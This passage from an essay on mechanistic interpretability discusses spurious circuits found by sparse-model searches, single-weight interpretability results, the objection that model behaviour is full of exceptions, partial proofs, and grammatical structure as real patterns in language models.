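- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names are male or both are female. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it could not have been following the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of those circuits followed the second rule.

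Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had never learned to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. Removing parts of a network can evidently create a behaviour that the full network didn't have, as well as reveal one it did.

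Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than the sparse training, and notes that fixing removed parts at zero, as most of these experiments did, may have made it worse. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because its predictions held in the full network. A low loss on the original task is not enough to show that any of the other circuits matches the network.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, find where in a large body of text the predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, matters around words such as "called" and "shouted". They then test the rule on new text. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies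 undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it only elsewhere undoes at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions.

In the two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but even in the better sparse model, most nonzero weights have no short description of this kind. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not how it affects the output. A complete set of them would be component labels for the smallest possible components, and a reader could not derive any output from it.

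### The objection from exceptions

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the difficulty lies in the tasks, and that better methods won't remove it. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. Researchers turned to large networks because the rules they could write down missed too many cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if a few sentences could capture what a model does, the model could probably be far smaller.

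A short explanation must therefore leave out the many cases that fit no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones. If a model gives harmful help on 100 out of a million requests, the account "it refuses every harmful request" is right about 999,900 of them but fails on the 100 that a safety researcher wants to know about.

Their argument is stronger against short accounts than against finite accounts in general. They consider an explanation of about a paragraph, which a person could hold in mind, but a finite account could fill several books, as a grammar of English does. A model can also be much larger than the shortest description of what it does. The network that adds modulo 113 has thousands of weights, but four axioms are enough to account for its outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites evidence that a network's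 internal complexity can fall when it starts to handle new examples correctly, as if it were replacing memorised cases with a rule.

But those tasks have rules to find. Where exceptions have no pattern, a complete account has to list them all, and its length approaches that of a lookup table. Nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour consists of such exceptions. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

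Davidson's theory suggests a partial way around the pedestrian problem. His axiom for "runs" assumes the reader knows what running is. An account of a network could likewise use "pedestrian" without defining it in terms of pixels, and state how the network combines that classification with others, such as whether the light is red. These rules could be short even if a description of how the network recognises pedestrians would not be. But the word "pedestrian" would still hide exceptions, because the network may apply it to a statue or fail to apply it to someone in a wheelchair, and a reader could not tell from the account when this would happen.

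### Settling for less than a full account

Researchers can explain one behaviour instead of a whole model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The quotation-mark and bracket circuits show that this can work for simple tasks. But the explanation may not hold outside the chosen inputs, and those inputs can be hard to define. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months identifying the parts responsible for one task. Those parts explained the behaviour less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Deciding which texts involve deception is also much harder than deciding which strings need a closing quotation mark.

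An account can also allow for exceptions and give their frequency. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers in a sum get longer. It fits Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but fails completely for Gemini Pro. The researchers suspected that Pro uses different methods for different lengths. They wrote a prompt that made all three models split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, and the formula then fitted all three. The formula's initial failure was useful because it led to a hypothesis about Pro, which the results with the new prompt supported. These results also show that an error rate can depend on the prompt as well as the model.

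Simon, Kunin and colleagues (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026) defend this attitude for theories of how networks learn. They say that such a theory should leave out detail to gain insight and make clear where it breaks down, as theories in physics do. But their theory is about averages. Knowing that 2% of long sums come out wrong is enough for someone deciding how often to check the results. It is not enough when someone is deliberately searching for wrong answers, because they can reuse any input that produces one.

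A third reply is that researchers may be able to find and fix faults with a collection of partial descriptions, each proved correct for a stated set of inputs, instead of a single account. Software engineers already work this way when they prove that one routine in a web browser never writes to the wrong part of memory, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash. For a language model, a comparable proof would show that a certain circuit cannot affect the output unless some internal condition holds. A researcher could then trace a fault to that circuit, repair it, and prove that the repair leaves the model's other outputs on those inputs unchanged.

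This answers the objection best where it applies, because a proof over a whole set of inputs has no hidden exceptions inside that set. It also does not matter if several descriptions fit. But existing proofs cover small networks or tiny regions of input, such as slight changes to three images. A collection of proofs also establishes nothing about inputs that none of them covers, which may include the unusual ones that worried Hendrycks and Hiscott. To derive outputs from the collection, a reader would need further statements about which description applies to which input and what happens when two overlap.

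### Patterns without circuits

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to begin explaining a model with its large-scale regularities, as meteorologists begin with weather fronts rather than molecules. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend a similar idea in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, where they argue that grammatical structure can be real in a language model even if no circuit corresponds to it.

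Futrell and Mahowald think that the structures of linguistic theory are real patterns, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, in both brains and language models. People believe many things they have never thought about, for example that the moon is not made of cheese. Probably nothing in the brain corresponds to each such belief, but we predict what people will say and do much better by attributing beliefs to them than by ignoring beliefs. On Dennett's view, that makes beliefs real patterns rather than convenient fictions. The log of a model's beliefs that Chalmers proposed could be justified in the same way.

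In the sentence "What did Asa eat?", "what" stands for the thing eaten, although it comes at the beginning. Linguists describe this as a link between a filler, "what", and a gap after "eat", and use the same description for other constructions, such as "the apple that Asa ate". If the description correctly predicts which sentences a model assigns high probability to, including new ones, it captures something about the model even without an examination of its internals. Futrell and Mahowald also cite a study in which interventions on one part of a network revealed common processing across related constructions of this kind.

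This fits well with the Davidsonian approach, which does not require any neuron to have a meaning. It also explains why failing to find a tidy circuit is not decisive. Futrell and Mahowald point out that if linguistic competence required a circuit that computes a certain function exactly, neither a brain nor a large network would be linguistically competent.

However, the argument does not show that every pattern is an account. A grammar mainly states which sentences are correct, and a model can depart from it. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that models sometimes represent the structure of a sentence wrongly and do not always extend patterns to new sentences as people do. A grammar alone gives the wrong output condition in those cases, as the rule for addition did for the network that dropped its carries, so an account must state the exceptions separately.

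Interpretability may not yield clean statements of what a language model computes. The philosopher Raphaël Millière hopes that it will show in detail which algorithms models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald are more doubtful, because a network's computations are spread over many parts and often approximate, and a sufficiently flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They expect that researchers may have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithm a model is using, even for behaviour that a grammar describes well.
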